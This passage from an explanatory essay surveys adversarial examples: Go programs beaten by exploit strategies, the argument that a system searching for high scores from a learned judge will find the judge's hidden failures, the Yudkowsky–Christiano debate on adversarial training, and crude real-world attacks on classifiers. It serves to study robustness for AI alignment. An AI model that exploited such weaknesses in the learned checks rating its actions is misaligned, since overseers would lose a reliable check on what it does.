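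A month later, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can now beat the strongest programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones. This is weak evidence, because 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) includes no game records or program versions.

Even so, the Go results make the general conclusion more plausible. They show that a system can be superhuman on average and still fail severely, in a task unrelated to photographs. But they come from a single game and from programs that mostly follow the same design.

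### Searching against a learned judge

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "prototypical warmup problem" for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions. A classifier has to label an exponentially large set of images correctly, and this problem remains unsolved after more than a decade of work. They think it may be even harder to make an aligned system behave well across an exponentially large set of images and texts. They also expect language models to have the same kind of misalignment, with a great many meaningless strings of text leading a model to predict the same next word with high confidence.

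Alignment is harder than image recognition partly because correct answers are harder to obtain. A slightly altered photograph of a cat normally keeps the label "cat", so researchers can label a huge number of new images without checking each one. Good behaviour has no comparable rule, because changing one word of an instruction can reverse the right response. The number of possible inputs does not by itself make alignment harder. There are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, but about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible CIFAR-10 pictures.

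The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* considers an AI system that uses a learned function to rate possible actions and chooses the one with the highest rating. It argues that this is unsafe even if the function is right almost all the time on natural inputs, because a large search will reach unnatural inputs on which the function may behave very differently.

For example, suppose one plan in a million is bad but gets a higher score from the function than any good plan. A system that considered a single random plan would almost never encounter such an error, but a system that chose the highest-scoring of ten million random plans would choose a bad one more than 99.99% of the time, even with nobody attacking it.

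Nguyen and colleagues observed this effect in image classifiers. Their evolutionary search kept the images that scored highest, and it mostly produced static and patterns. The claim that a search over plans would go wrong as easily is an extrapolation. KataGo is a partial counterexample, because it also uses a learned function to guide a search, yet more search made it harder to beat. This is probably because its search follows the actual rules of Go, so looking far enough ahead reveals the capture. The danger is greater when the learned function is the only check on the result.

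The essay's outlook on fixing the problem is fairly hopeful. It describes a 2018 disagreement between the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned, which a powerful intelligence could find, and he thought no feasible amount of extra computing would remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying all perturbed images correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, but that adversarial training would probably work if the network and dataset were large enough.

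*Ironing Out the Squiggles* leans towards Christiano's view, mainly because the perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues computed against robust networks also changed what people saw. It also cites Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST network. Attacks on that network with a large L2 budget made changes a person would recognise, such as removing part of a 9's loop to turn it into a 7 or a 4.

The scaling study by Bartoldson and colleagues gives each side some support. More computing and better data helped, as Christiano would expect, but matching people would take an impractical amount, which is closer to what Yudkowsky predicted.

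One reader of the essay raised a more basic difficulty in a comment. Adversarial training requires a limit on what the attacker may do and a correct answer for every altered input. Neither is available when the attacker is a powerful system searching through all possible actions. People could supply the answers, but only slowly, and their judgement may have adversarial examples too.

### What real attackers do

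Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service that someone could attack only with an invisible change, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway.

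The real attacks they describe are similarly crude. People who stream pirated video crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright detectors. Spammers hide text in images they build from scratch. Users of Not Hotdog, a phone app that recognises hot dogs, fooled it with everyday objects and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume.

These cases involve piracy, spam and jokes, not accidents or injuries. Researchers made the stickers on road signs and the stripes that mislead stereo cameras as demonstrations. There is very little evidence here of harm to deployed vision systems, although a paper from 2018 cannot cover later attacks.

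Gilmer and colleagues also argue that a defence against small perturbations can make a system easier to attack in other ways. An attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%, so the attacker would need about 8 pictures on average instead of 21.

The robust MNIST network also misclassified digits with obvious changes that left them readable. Drawing lines at random across a digit produced an error after a median of six tries. Altering only the background reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

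Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with part of its argument. He thought the number of inputs a model gets wrong usually matters less for security than whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method, for example, produces only one altered copy of each picture, a tiny share of the possible inputs, but that copy fools most undefended models.

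### Chance, shared failures and cost

Hidden failures matter more when someone searches for them than when a system's inputs arise by chance. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited its weaknesses before they did. Once the ring strategy was public, other people could use it. Like an attacker, a system that searches for high scores from a learned judge may find the judge's hidden failures, even if nobody intends harm.

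Serious errors can also occur by chance, as the unaltered photographs in ImageNet-A show. But testers can find many of these errors by collecting more varied photographs, without computing a worst-case input.

Failures are more dangerous when different models share them. Suppose a system uses three models, each wrong on 1% of inputs, and fails only when all three are wrong. The system fails on one input in a million if their errors are independent, but on one in a hundred if they all fail on the same inputs. The photographs that Nie and colleagues altered misled ten commercial models most of the time, so using several models may give little protection against an attacker who looks for shared failures. Using several models should help more against failures like those Nakkiran isolated, which affect only one network.

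The harm a failure does can matter more than how often it happens. Under attack, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network still classified 45.8% of pictures correctly, while an ordinary network gets almost none right. But adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. If all errors are equally harmful, it is worth using only when more than about 15% of pictures are attacked. If an error on an attacked picture is a hundred times as harmful as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 0.17%. Someone sorting holiday photographs can therefore reasonably ignore adversarial examples, but even very rare ones are a reason for worry to anyone who expects a single failure of a powerful AI system to be catastrophic.
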